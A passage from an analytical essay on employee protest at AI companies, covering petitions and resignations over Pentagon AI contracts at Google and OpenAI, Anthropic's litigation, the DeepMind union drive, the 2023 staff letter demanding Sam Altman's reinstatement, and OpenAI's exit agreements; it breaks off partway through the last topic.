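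The growth in signatures is harder to interpret. The number of signatures from Google more than tripled in two days, no doubt partly because people saw colleagues signing. But in those two days Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's terms, the deadline passed, and OpenAI made its own deal. Any of these events could have led people to sign whether or not their colleagues had.

### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

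On February 27, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. Within hours of the collapse of Anthropic's talks, OpenAI had a Pentagon contract that allowed "all lawful use". The company said the contract protected both red lines, though some outside analysts found wide loopholes. Altman later apologized for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. OpenAI has published only part of the contract, so its employees could reasonably disagree about whether they got what they asked for.

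Google took two months longer, and its staff tried several other approaches in that time. Turner wrote a private petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to oppose a deal. More than 100 people had signed it when the New York Times learned of it, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*. About 250 eventually signed. Turner thought that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that Pichai might listen to a threat from one person the company could hardly replace. Dean had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, so Turner hoped he would be willing to make such a threat.

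Turner also sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal for contract terms and a review body to advise on deals. Hassabis asked him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it, but they never did. According to Turner, senior managers kept telling him that Google would not sign an "all lawful use" deal.

In late April, more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified military work. More than 20 of them were directors, senior directors or vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* explains their argument that Google could not monitor what the military did with its models on classified networks cut off from the internet. If so, banning particular uses would do little, and only refusing all classified work would be a reliable safeguard.

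Reports that Google had signed came within a day. The contract allowed use for "any lawful government purpose". It included a statement that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this did not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, said that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee some protection against domestic surveillance that Google's lacked. In his reading, Google also had to remove technical safeguards that blocked lawful uses the government wanted.

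Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, defended the contract to employees (Miller, 2026, *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*). On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft, for work on classified networks. The February signers had hoped for a common front, but little of it remained by then.

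### Anthropic in court

The Pentagon formally designated Claude a supply-chain risk on March 3, and three days later ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days. Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9. Hours later, more than 30 OpenAI and Google employees, including Dean, filed an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders advise a court. They signed in a personal capacity.

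The brief may have had an unintended effect. One former official told the New York Times that the Google names on it had added to some officials' doubts about whether the company would stick to a deal. Turner thinks this helped delay Google's contract. That is plausible, but the delay didn't lead to better terms.

A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 against Anthropic on September 25. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk.

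Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicted with a California federal court's ruling on a parallel designation. The ruling still stood on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take up the case.

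### People who left over the contracts

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned within days of its Pentagon deal. She said that domestic surveillance without judicial oversight and weapons that kill without human approval were lines that "deserved more deliberation than they got". She objected partly to how the company had made the decision.

Turner left Google after the April deal. A director followed in June, writing that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori resigned from Google DeepMind in October.

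Liguori's case shows that the date of a resignation can be a poor guide to its cause. She had been protesting since August 2025, when she returned from maternity leave and wrote to her team about Nimbus. A senior manager refused her request to discuss the contract at a team meeting, and she says the company deleted links she posted if they contained the word "genocide". She stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public in April 2026, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on October 20.

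Liguori also took a legal risk by speaking out, because Google's employees sign a lifetime promise not to disparage the company. She told Breese that she had been ready to be fired but that "being sued by Google is different". In November, after she had spoken out, a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the promise against people who criticize Google after leaving.

Jeff Dean's departure is the most ambiguous. He stayed after Google signed the Pentagon deal, and Turner publicly criticized him for staying. By August he had left, although Pichai had tried to keep him. Turner updated his essay to say that Dean had honored his 2018 pledge, but acknowledged that no public information connects the departure to the deal. Leaving a job is not much of a financial sacrifice for someone of Dean's wealth and reputation, and he could have had many reasons for it. Google's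 leaders would have learned far more from a private threat to resign before the contract was signed.

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Some employees concluded that petitions were too weak and turned to labor law. In May 2026, DeepMind staff in London asked Google to recognize two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. They wanted Google to end military use of its AI by the US and Israel, restore the pledge it had dropped in 2025 and create an independent ethics body. In a vote of CWU members at DeepMind, 98 percent supported the bid, but Nolan (2026) notes in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that employees generally had not voted. People who join a union to oppose military contracts are likely to support the bid.

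Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily for bargaining over pay, hours and holiday, but offered talks through a public mediation service, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). John Chadfield of the CWU said the human-resources staff Google sent treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith and had listened to employees on both sides, Bot Mutiny reported. In November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the UK body that handles such disputes, to confirm they had enough support for a ballot.

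The ballot would cover about 1,200 people, and organizers hope more than half will vote, according to Steinhorn. Unlike a petition, it would count opponents as well as supporters. It would still be an imperfect measure of opinion about military work, since people may also want a union because of pay or job security.

### Size, cost and results

The letters differ widely in how many people signed them and what happened afterwards. Shares in the table are approximate and are based on total staff at the time.

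| Letter | Demand | Signers | Risk to signers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven, 2018 | Cancel the contract; never build warfare technology | 4,000, or 5% of Alphabet | Low while so many signed | Google left Maven and adopted limits, which it removed in 2025 |
| Nimbus, 2021 | End the contract | 90 at Google and 300 at Amazon, under 0.1% of each | Feared retaliation; anonymous | Contract continued |
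| DeepMind, 2024 | End military access | 200, or 5% of the lab | Higher, soon after the Nimbus dismissals | No policy change; a union drive later |
| Microsoft, 2025 | End Israeli military contracts | Over 1,000, under 1% | Dismissal for disruptive protest | Some services cut off for one unit |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | Refuse two uses | Nearly 1,000, under 1% of the two companies | Low; anonymity available | Both companies accepted "lawful use" terms |
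| Letter to Pichai, 2026 | Refuse classified work | 600, later about 1,000; up to 0.5% of Alphabet | Career risk, especially for named managers | Google signed anyway |

A smaller share of Google's employees signed in 2026 than in 2018, probably in part because some had changed their minds about military work. Russia's invasion of Ukraine led many people to think better of defense technology. But a DeepMind researcher also told Nolan that many colleagues had never heard of the deal or the letter, because Google hadn't announced either one internally. Years of layoffs had also made people more afraid for their jobs. Surveys of AI workers about defense work can separate these explanations better than signature counts can.

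Google's leaders also had more to lose by giving in than in 2018, when they could drop a small contract and expect little worse than criticism. By April 2026 the Pentagon had tried to drive Anthropic out of military supply chains for refusing its terms, and competitors had already accepted those terms. In the bargain that Gehlbach describes, the punishment of Anthropic made conceding much riskier, so the same number of angry employees would have achieved less even if Google had valued them just as highly.

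### Which motive fits

Financial stake is the easiest of the three motives to rule out, since signers wanted their employers to give up revenue. But they stood to lose little through their shares, and the serious risks were dismissal and a damaged career. Breese puts Alphabet's value at around $3.5 trillion. If losing Nimbus had reduced that by the contract's full $1.2 billion, surely an overestimate, an employee with $500,000 of stock would have lost about $170.

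OpenAI's employees had more at stake, and it is less clear whether opposing the deal was in their financial interest. Hegseth had at first claimed that military contractors must stop using Claude even for unrelated work, which threatened Anthropic's business with large companies. An OpenAI employee who wanted their company to take the same stand as Anthropic was risking the value of shares they couldn't easily sell. But some customers boycotted ChatGPT after OpenAI signed, so an employee who cared only about money might have opposed the deal too.

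Loyalty to what the company used to promise explains the letters better than loyalty to its current leaders, which would have kept most signers quiet. According to Turner, Google acquired DeepMind in 2014 on an explicit promise that the military would never use its AI. One DeepMind employee told Nolan that a union might help leaders stand up for what they had "preached and publicly endorsed" for two decades. Hirschman would have seen these people as loyal members who complain because they want the organization back as it was.

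Some objections in the letters are about technical safety, and others are moral or political. A rough way to tell them apart is to ask whether the signer would still object if the model worked perfectly. Someone who expects a model to misidentify targets would be reassured if it stopped making errors, so their objection is about technical safety. Someone who opposes mass surveillance has a moral or political objection, and would object even more to an accurate model because it would make surveillance more effective.

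Many signers expressed both. The employees who wrote to Pichai in April said that AI systems "can centralize power and that they do make mistakes" (Bloomberg, *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work*, 2026). The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan warned that Google had not specifically trained or evaluated its general-purpose models for surveillance or weapons. Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was inadequate for deploying AI safely in military settings and for developing superintelligence (王, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, 2026). Even Liguori, whose main objection was to helping kill people, wrote in her resignation letter that racing to deploy AI agents in the present world was "a terrible idea", Biddle reported.

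A board should give these statements different weight. An engineer who says that nobody has tested a model for choosing targets has relevant knowledge that directors probably lack. The same engineer has no special expertise on whether Israel or the United States should be fighting a war, but may still be right about it and may have good reason to refuse to help. Employees can also reveal facts about the controls. Turner's public statement that Google could not veto military uses and had agreed to adjust its safety filters was more useful to outsiders than a few hundred more signatures would have been, because lawyers could check it against the contract.

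### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The case for military work is that democracies need capable defenses, including against governments that will not put comparable limits on their own AI. Hassabis has justified Google's position by citing the need to work with Western democracies. A company that refuses also loses any influence it might have had over how the military uses the technology. Another supplier may take its place, as Amazon and Microsoft took Google's in Maven, and that supplier may be less careful.

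Another argument concerns authority, since voters can remove a government that misuses weapons but never chose Google's staff or Anthropic's executives. Altman said that it is "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026) defends the Pentagon's position that it need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. That seems right, within limits, because a military that depends on a model has good reason to worry about someone else switching off part of it.

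The protesters' best reply is that "lawful" is a weak limit when the law is out of date. US agencies can buy personal data from commercial brokers and have AI combine it into detailed profiles. Legal experts told Nolan that this may amount to mass surveillance without breaking current law. Voters also can't judge uses that the government keeps classified. Turner adds that someone can accept the whole case for arming democracies and still want contracts that permit missile defense but exclude autonomous targeting. A government's right to set policy also doesn't oblige any particular company or engineer to help carry it out.

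That last point is strongest when the government can still turn to other suppliers after a refusal. The signers of "We Will Not Be Divided" wanted the leading labs to refuse together, which would in effect have let a few companies decide what the military could do with the best AI. DeepMind's organizers want each employee to have the right to decline projects on moral grounds. That right is much less open to this objection, because it would protect a person's conscience and leave the decision about the contract to others. If enough hard-to-replace researchers used it at once, though, the result might be similar.

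## The 2023 letter demanding Sam Altman's return

In November 2023, about 97 percent of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned and gave Sam Altman his job back. No letter about military work drew signatures from nearly as large a share of a workforce. The crisis is also unusually well documented, because several of the people involved later testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Press reports from 2023 emphasized money and pressure from colleagues as reasons for signing, while the signers who testified talked mainly about saving the company.

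### Five days in November

On Friday, November 17, OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had lost confidence in Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications" with directors. It gave no examples. Four directors had decided to remove him. Ilya Sutskever was a co-founder and the chief scientist, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner came from outside the company and held no equity in it. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chair of the board. Brockman quit that evening. SiliconANGLE (2023) relayed a report that three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Madry and Szymon Sidor, also left that day.

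On Saturday, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that The Washington Post obtained that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, safety or security practices. He called it "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". That weekend the directors also spoke to Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever, who opposed the idea, later testified that the talks were very brief and that Anthropic had raised practical obstacles.

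Murati broke with the directors within two days. On Sunday she told one of them that she planned to bring Altman and Brockman back, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. The directors replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, then announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI unit and committed to hiring any OpenAI employee who wanted to join them.

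The employees' letter appeared on Monday. Shear promised to hire an independent investigator within 30 days, Fortune (2023) reported. The directors were still willing to test whether employees would really quit, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*. The directors gave in late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, and D'Angelo stayed on a new board with Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024.

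The board also faced pressure from investors and customers. Venture investors were exploring legal action, and some considered writing down their OpenAI holdings to zero, apparently to pressure the directors. Customers had started asking rivals Anthropic and Cohere about switching. The directors might have held out longer if they had faced only the letter, so a workforce without help from investors could probably achieve less than OpenAI's employees did.

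### What the signers threatened, and how many there were

The signers wrote that the board's conduct had shown it was not competent to oversee OpenAI. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* records their complaint that the directors had never provided written evidence for their allegations, despite many requests. They also accused the directors of telling executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". They didn't argue that Altman had been candid with the board, and most of them had no way of knowing whether he had.

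The signers' threat was softer than many headlines suggested. Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* quotes them as saying they "may choose to resign" and join Altman at Microsoft. They said Microsoft had assured them of positions for everyone. In the last sentence, they wrote more firmly that they "will take this step imminently" unless the board met their demands. Signing the letter did not count as giving notice, and an employee who later stayed would not have broken any agreement.

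The letter demanded that all the directors resign, appoint two new lead independent directors "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and reinstate both Altman and Brockman, VentureBeat reported. Employees had to sign for all of these demands or none, even if they wanted new directors without Altman, or Altman back under the old directors. Those who didn't sign therefore did not necessarily support the directors. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's team for controlling highly capable AI, agreed that the board should resign but did not sign because he had doubts about some details, including the new board's independence. He also noticed pressure to sign, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #8*.

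The number of signers rose throughout Monday, which explains most of the disagreement between reports. The first list had 505 names, or 72 percent of the company based on the workforce of 700 given in early reports, and 66 percent based on the figure of about 770 that soon became standard. The Decoder (2023) cited employees who posted totals of 650 and later 730, while Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) put the total above 700 by Monday afternoon. Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* gave more than 737. The highest figure, 747 by the end of Monday, came from people with direct knowledge who spoke to the Financial Times, whose article The Irish Times republished.

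Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) still reported "at least 725" on Tuesday, so some outlets were evidently repeating older counts. The differences barely matter for judging the strength of the revolt, since between 96 and 97 percent of employees signed. Between 23 and 32 did not, and some of them may have been away.

### Money and pressure in the reports of the time

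Employees had a direct financial reason to want Altman back. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from them in a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation at the start of the year. The offer was due to close in early December, and Thrive had not yet wired the money. *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023) called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. The South China Morning Post reported that Thrive was still going ahead on the assumption that he would return. In the week before his dismissal, sellers had been offering blocks of OpenAI shares at valuations above $100 billion, but that market disappeared on the Friday he was dismissed.

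The sums were large even for ordinary employees. Base salaries typically started at $300,000, and equity packages were worth $2 million over four years, according to Best of AI's summary of a Business Insider report. Someone halfway through such a package would have had about $1 million in vested units, not counting any rise in their value since the grant. If the staff left, those units might be worth nothing. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) reports that one employee told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake".

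Microsoft's offer made it less financially risky for employees to threaten to resign, though how much less is unclear. Analysts at SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft to replace the lost units with its own stock, in packages worth more than $10 million for people who had spent several years at OpenAI. Microsoft promised to match employees' pay, but only verbally, and some doubted that it would. Fortune (2023) reported that Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, also publicly offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned.

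Few employees seem to have wanted to work for Microsoft, which they considered slow and bureaucratic. A former employee who was still in touch with current staff told Business Insider that the letter "was sort of a bluff that ultimately worked", but this is a secondhand judgment about what hundreds of people intended. DailyAI reported that, according to insiders, employees were ready to leave OpenAI but hoped to find jobs at other AI startups. If the board had refused their demands, OpenAI might have lost most of its researchers even if hardly any of them wanted to go to Microsoft.

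Reports differ on who wrote the letter. Shontell understood that one of the venture capital firms had helped draft it, while Business Insider attributed it to a group of longtime employees with the most influence and money at stake. Both may be right, since Shontell didn't give details and the investor could have done anything from correcting a sentence to choosing the demands. Either way, the writers probably had more to lose financially than the typical signer, and an investor's help with the drafting wouldn't explain why the other 700 agreed.

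Some employees signed under pressure. In December 2023, the Washington Post reported that people who identified themselves as OpenAI staff had described "intense peer pressure" on social media and on Blind, an anonymous app that checks users' work email addresses (quoted in Slashdot's *Before Sam Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Leaders Were Warned of Abusive Behavior*). Nobody knows how many people felt this way. But an employee deciding on Monday night could see that nearly everyone else had signed, that the list of signers was public, and that Altman might soon be back in charge.

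### What signers said under oath

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company in 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning its charitable purpose to enrich themselves, and asked for $150 billion in damages and their removal. Altman's dismissal in November 2023 was a side issue, but both sides questioned witnesses about it. Three witnesses had signed the letter and explained why they wanted Altman back.

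The most surprising signatory was Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. In a deposition on October 1, 2025, he said that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. He denied a newspaper report that he had expected employees to cheer, but said he had not expected them to "feel strongly either way". He badly misjudged their reaction, even though he had worked with many of them for years.

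At the trial in May 2026, Sutskever said he had changed sides because he felt that "the company would be destroyed" otherwise (Hemmadi, 2026, *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*). He called his support for reinstatement a "Hail Mary", meaning a desperate last attempt, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case*. He had avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not know at first about Microsoft's plan to absorb the staff, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

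Murati's position was similar. In recorded testimony, she said Altman had been "creating chaos" among executives by telling one person one thing and another the opposite, and that he had sometimes deceived her. She still wanted him to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart," she said, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

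Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. She understood at the time that Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from disintegrating. She could prefer that outcome without trusting Altman, so it would be a mistake to count her signature as a safety researcher's endorsement of him.

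### The directors' reasons and their silence

Toner testified that no single incident led to the dismissal. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports her testimony that the directors had seen "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and candor and his resistance to oversight. McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns", including lies, repeated crises and complaints from senior leaders. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to Piedmont Exedra.

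Much of the directors' written evidence came from a 52-page memo that Sutskever had prepared at their request. He wrote on its first page that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying" and set his executives against one another. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. The two executives who had done the most to document the case against Altman both signed the letter to bring him back, and neither later testified that the complaints had been false.

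The memo had serious weaknesses. In his deposition, Sutskever acknowledged that he had relied on Murati for several claims about other people without checking with them. For example, he accused Altman of lying about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go before a board that reviewed models' safety before release. Sutskever did not know whether the model had gone through that review. When he wrote the memo, he thought he knew Altman's position on the review, but he later realized he had only heard about it secondhand. He had suggested colleagues for the directors to interview but didn't know whether anyone had spoken to them. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

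Lightcap's assurance that the dismissal had nothing to do with safety was therefore true only in a narrow sense. The directors didn't accuse Altman of releasing a dangerous model. But a board that supervises safety depends on what the chief executive tells it, so doubts about his honesty affect its ability to judge whether models are safe. Employees who heard only Lightcap's version had little reason to think that safety was involved.

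The directors still gave staff almost no explanation, probably because publishing the evidence would have exposed the people who supplied it. Several employees had told the board that they feared retaliation from Altman, according to the Washington Post article that Slashdot quotes. Murati was the obvious source of many of the screenshots, and the directors had put her in charge on Friday. Sutskever had also feared that if Altman learned of the directors' discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear", and had sent the memo in a form that vanished after it was read. That fear can explain the secrecy before November 17 but not the silence afterwards.

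Because the directors stayed silent, others explained the dismissal for them. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". By Sutskever's account, when executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied to the effect that this could be consistent with the mission. That is a defensible reading of a charity's duties, since its purpose was to benefit humanity, not to preserve a company. But to employees who had heard no reason for the dismissal, it must have sounded as if the directors didn't care whether the employees' work survived.

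Toner said in December 2023 that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with what she considered an intimidation tactic (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

### Altman's reply, the law firm's review and the verdict

Altman disputed the directors' account at trial. "I was not trying to deceive the Board," he said, expressing regret for "misunderstandings". He accepted that there had been "a breakdown of trust" and a big difference of opinion, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. He said he had returned because he "cared about the mission and the people" and saw it as the last chance to build a lab with OpenAI's structure, California Insider reported. Musk's lawyer pressed him on his conditions for returning, which included the old board's departure.

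After Altman's return, Taylor and Summers oversaw a review by the law firm WilmerHale, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's conclusions in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the company's finances. It concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also criticized the directors for acting without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

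Those conclusions are less favorable to Altman than they may appear, because a board can have good reasons to dismiss a chief executive even when his conduct doesn't require it. The review also began in an awkward position, since the directors who supervised it had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence, but he was too far removed from the review to judge its integrity.

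On May 18, 2026, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had missed the two- to three-year deadlines for filing his claims. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the claims, and Musk said he would appeal. The jury had heard a great deal about Altman's honesty, but it did not have to decide whether he had misled the board or why employees had wanted him back.

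### Testing the motives

The press reports and the testimony point to different motives for signing. Some signers wanted to protect OpenAI despite having a low opinion of Altman, so loyalty to the company and loyalty to him are separate motives.

| Motive | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Financial stake | The share sale depended on Altman's return, and at least one employee said money was at stake | Sutskever, Murati and Campbell gave other reasons |
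| Loyalty to Altman | Four people quit on the first day, before Microsoft's offer | Sutskever and Murati signed although both thought he misled people |
| Loyalty to the company | Sutskever and Murati feared it would collapse | The signers were threatening to cause that collapse |
| Safety judgment | Campbell expected Microsoft to care less about safety | Some safety researchers seem to have been slower to sign |

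Almost anyone who signed the letter could truthfully say they wanted to save the company. If OpenAI had collapsed, a safety researcher would have lost a lab with a nonprofit board, an admirer of Altman would have seen his work ruined, and an employee with $1 million in vested units could have lost all of it. So when a witness says they wanted to prevent a collapse, we still don't know which of these losses troubled them most.

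The fear of collapse also grew as more people signed. OpenAI would fall apart only if enough people left, and each new signature made that more likely if the board refused. Someone who was indifferent to Altman on Monday morning, when 505 colleagues had signed, had a much stronger reason to sign by evening, when more than 700 had. Late signers may have wanted the safety of a crowd, but unlike people in the threshold cascades that Granovetter described, they could also see that their colleagues' threat had changed what would happen if the board refused.

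These motives are harder to separate because nearly everyone signed. If half the employees had signed, we could compare signing rates between people with and without vested units. But suppose 300 employees had units they could sell and all signed, while 447 of the other 470 did. The rates would be 100 and 95 percent, and a few people being on holiday could explain the difference. Recent hires, many of whom had little to sell, must also have signed in large numbers. That suggests the tender offer doesn't fully explain the signatures, although the recent hires' future pay also depended on the company.

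The early lists are more useful than the final total. When the letter had 702 names, about 91 percent of the company, it had been signed by only five of the nine people still at OpenAI who had co-written a 2023 paper on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. If each of the nine had been as likely to sign as the average employee, a result that low would occur about once in 190 tries. But people noticed this group because its names were missing, so the calculation exaggerates how unusual the result is. Jan Leike, one of the four who had not signed, had publicly called for the board to resign. Some safety researchers may have been more hesitant about Altman than their colleagues were, without siding with the directors.

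Acts that involved a real loss are better evidence than the signatures. The researchers who quit on Friday left before the letter and Microsoft's offer, although they could guess that Altman would start something new and want them to join. Their exits are good evidence that they were loyal to him or thought the board was wrong. Madry led the team that evaluated potential risks from AI, so at least one person with a safety job took Altman's side when doing so could have meant a real loss.

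Sutskever's vote to dismiss Altman probably put more money at risk than any other act of the five days. His stake was worth about $7 billion in May 2026, or about 0.8 percent of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. The same share at the 2023 tender price would have been worth roughly $700 million, and he may well have owned a larger share then. He risked that by voting against Altman, so he probably meant what he wrote in the memo. His reasons for later signing the letter are less clear, because signing served both the company he wanted to save and his own fortune. He testified that he had not been concerned about losing his equity.

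### The limits of testimony

Testimony is more reliable than an anonymous quotation about "a bluff", because witnesses under oath risk prosecution if they lie and opposing lawyers can confront them with documents. But the witnesses in *Musk v. Altman* testified two to three years after the events, and nearly all had an interest in how people would remember those events.

Sutskever still owned his stake in OpenAI, ran the competing company Safe Superintelligence, and believed that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Murati had also founded a rival. Toner and McCauley had their reputations as directors to defend, and Altman was a defendant. Campbell testified for Musk's side after leaving OpenAI, which had disbanded her safety team and one other. She may have wanted to explain why she once signed a letter supporting Altman. A witness's flattering explanation, such as having acted to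 save the company, therefore needs support from other evidence, though these interests don't show that anyone lied.

Some of the testimony is more convincing because it didn't help the speaker. Sutskever admitted that he had failed to check his claims and called the process "rushed". Murati said she had supported Altman's return, which complicated her criticism of him. Campbell said that Musk's own AI company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI did. Her account of the letter is also consistent with Microsoft's offer to hire everyone. Any messages they sent on November 20, 2023 would be better evidence still, because they would have been written before anyone knew the outcome.

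Even if all three signers were truthful, they could not speak for the other 744. Lawyers chose them because of what they knew about Altman or safety, and two were among the most senior people in the company. A random sample of three would not be much better. If half of all signers had acted mainly for money, a random sample of three would include none of them one time in eight. The employee who told Business Insider about "millions and millions of dollars" may have been typical or unusually frank.

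### What the directors could have done, and whether the staff were right

The directors had the authority to dismiss Altman. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said it is appropriate for a nonprofit's board to fire a chief executive who is not advancing its mission. The directors' failure was mostly poor preparation. Before the vote, they could have interviewed the people named in the memo or had an outside lawyer do it. Each interview would have increased the risk that Altman would find out, and some directors already thought he had lied to them in a campaign to remove Toner from the board. But their decision depended so heavily on one executive's screenshots that it was very hard to defend once that executive wanted it reversed.

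Securing Murati's commitment was probably the most important step the directors skipped, and one of the least risky, because she had supplied much of the evidence herself. If she had agreed in advance to stay as chief executive and explain the decision to staff, employees would have heard a reason from someone they knew. A refusal would have shown the directors before Friday that their plan was likely to fail.

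The directors might also have waited a few weeks for the tender offer to close. That would have removed employees' most immediate financial reason to sign and made a later letter easier to interpret. But Thrive and other investors would then have bought shares at an $86 billion valuation while the directors secretly planned to remove Altman, on whom that valuation partly depended. The investors would have had good reason to sue. Telling employees more carried fewer risks. Even a page of dated examples, with the sources disguised, would have let employees weigh the accusation against what they had seen of Altman.

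Many people think the staff rightly corrected a bad decision, and they have a reasonable case. The directors dismissed the head of a company of 770 people without a full inquiry, gave no reasons, appointed two interim chief executives in three days, and considered merging with a competitor over a weekend. Campbell's argument also has merit. If most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, the nonprofit's directors would have kept control of a company with few employees left, while the same researchers built the same technology under a board with no charitable mission.

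The opposing case is that the dispute was about whether Altman had been honest with his directors, and few of the 747 signatories had seen him deal with them. OpenAI had also deliberately given the final decision to people without equity, and McCauley testified that she had understood its structure to be designed to resist investor pressure. The letter helped move that decision to employees who owned a share of the profits, with investors encouraging them. Campbell herself worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

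Employees were well placed to see that the company was about to break up and that the directors couldn't explain themselves, so 747 signatures were strong evidence on both points, and the directors would have been reckless to ignore them. The signatures were much weaker evidence of Altman's candor. Suppose a letter of that size had a probability of 0.6 if he had been honest with the board and 0.5 if he hadn't, since people who thought him dishonest also signed. An observer who started at even odds should then have raised the probability that he was honest only to about 55 percent.

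## Exit agreements, the Right to Warn letter and whistleblower law

Former employees might have known more about Altman's candor than most of the 747 signers did, but few of them criticized OpenAI publicly in the months after he returned. In May 2024 outsiders learned that the company had required former employees to stay silent to keep their shares.

### How OpenAI's exit papers worked

On May 17, 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees to criticize the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, according to the passage that Willison (2024) quotes. Documents that Vox obtained over the next few days show the steps:

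1. Employees earned profit participation units over several years and tended to assume that vested units were theirs for good.
2. The founding documents of the company that held the units required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days. Otherwise the units would vanish.
3. A general release normally just waives legal claims, so an employee who noticed this condition had little reason to worry. The release that OpenAI actually gave to people who were leaving also contained a non-disparagement clause and a duty to keep the agreement itself secret.
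4. In two cases that Vox examined, the papers expired after seven days. One person asked for another week to review them, and a company representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days.
5. One former employee still refused and found a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and told him that he would be shut out of future tender offers.

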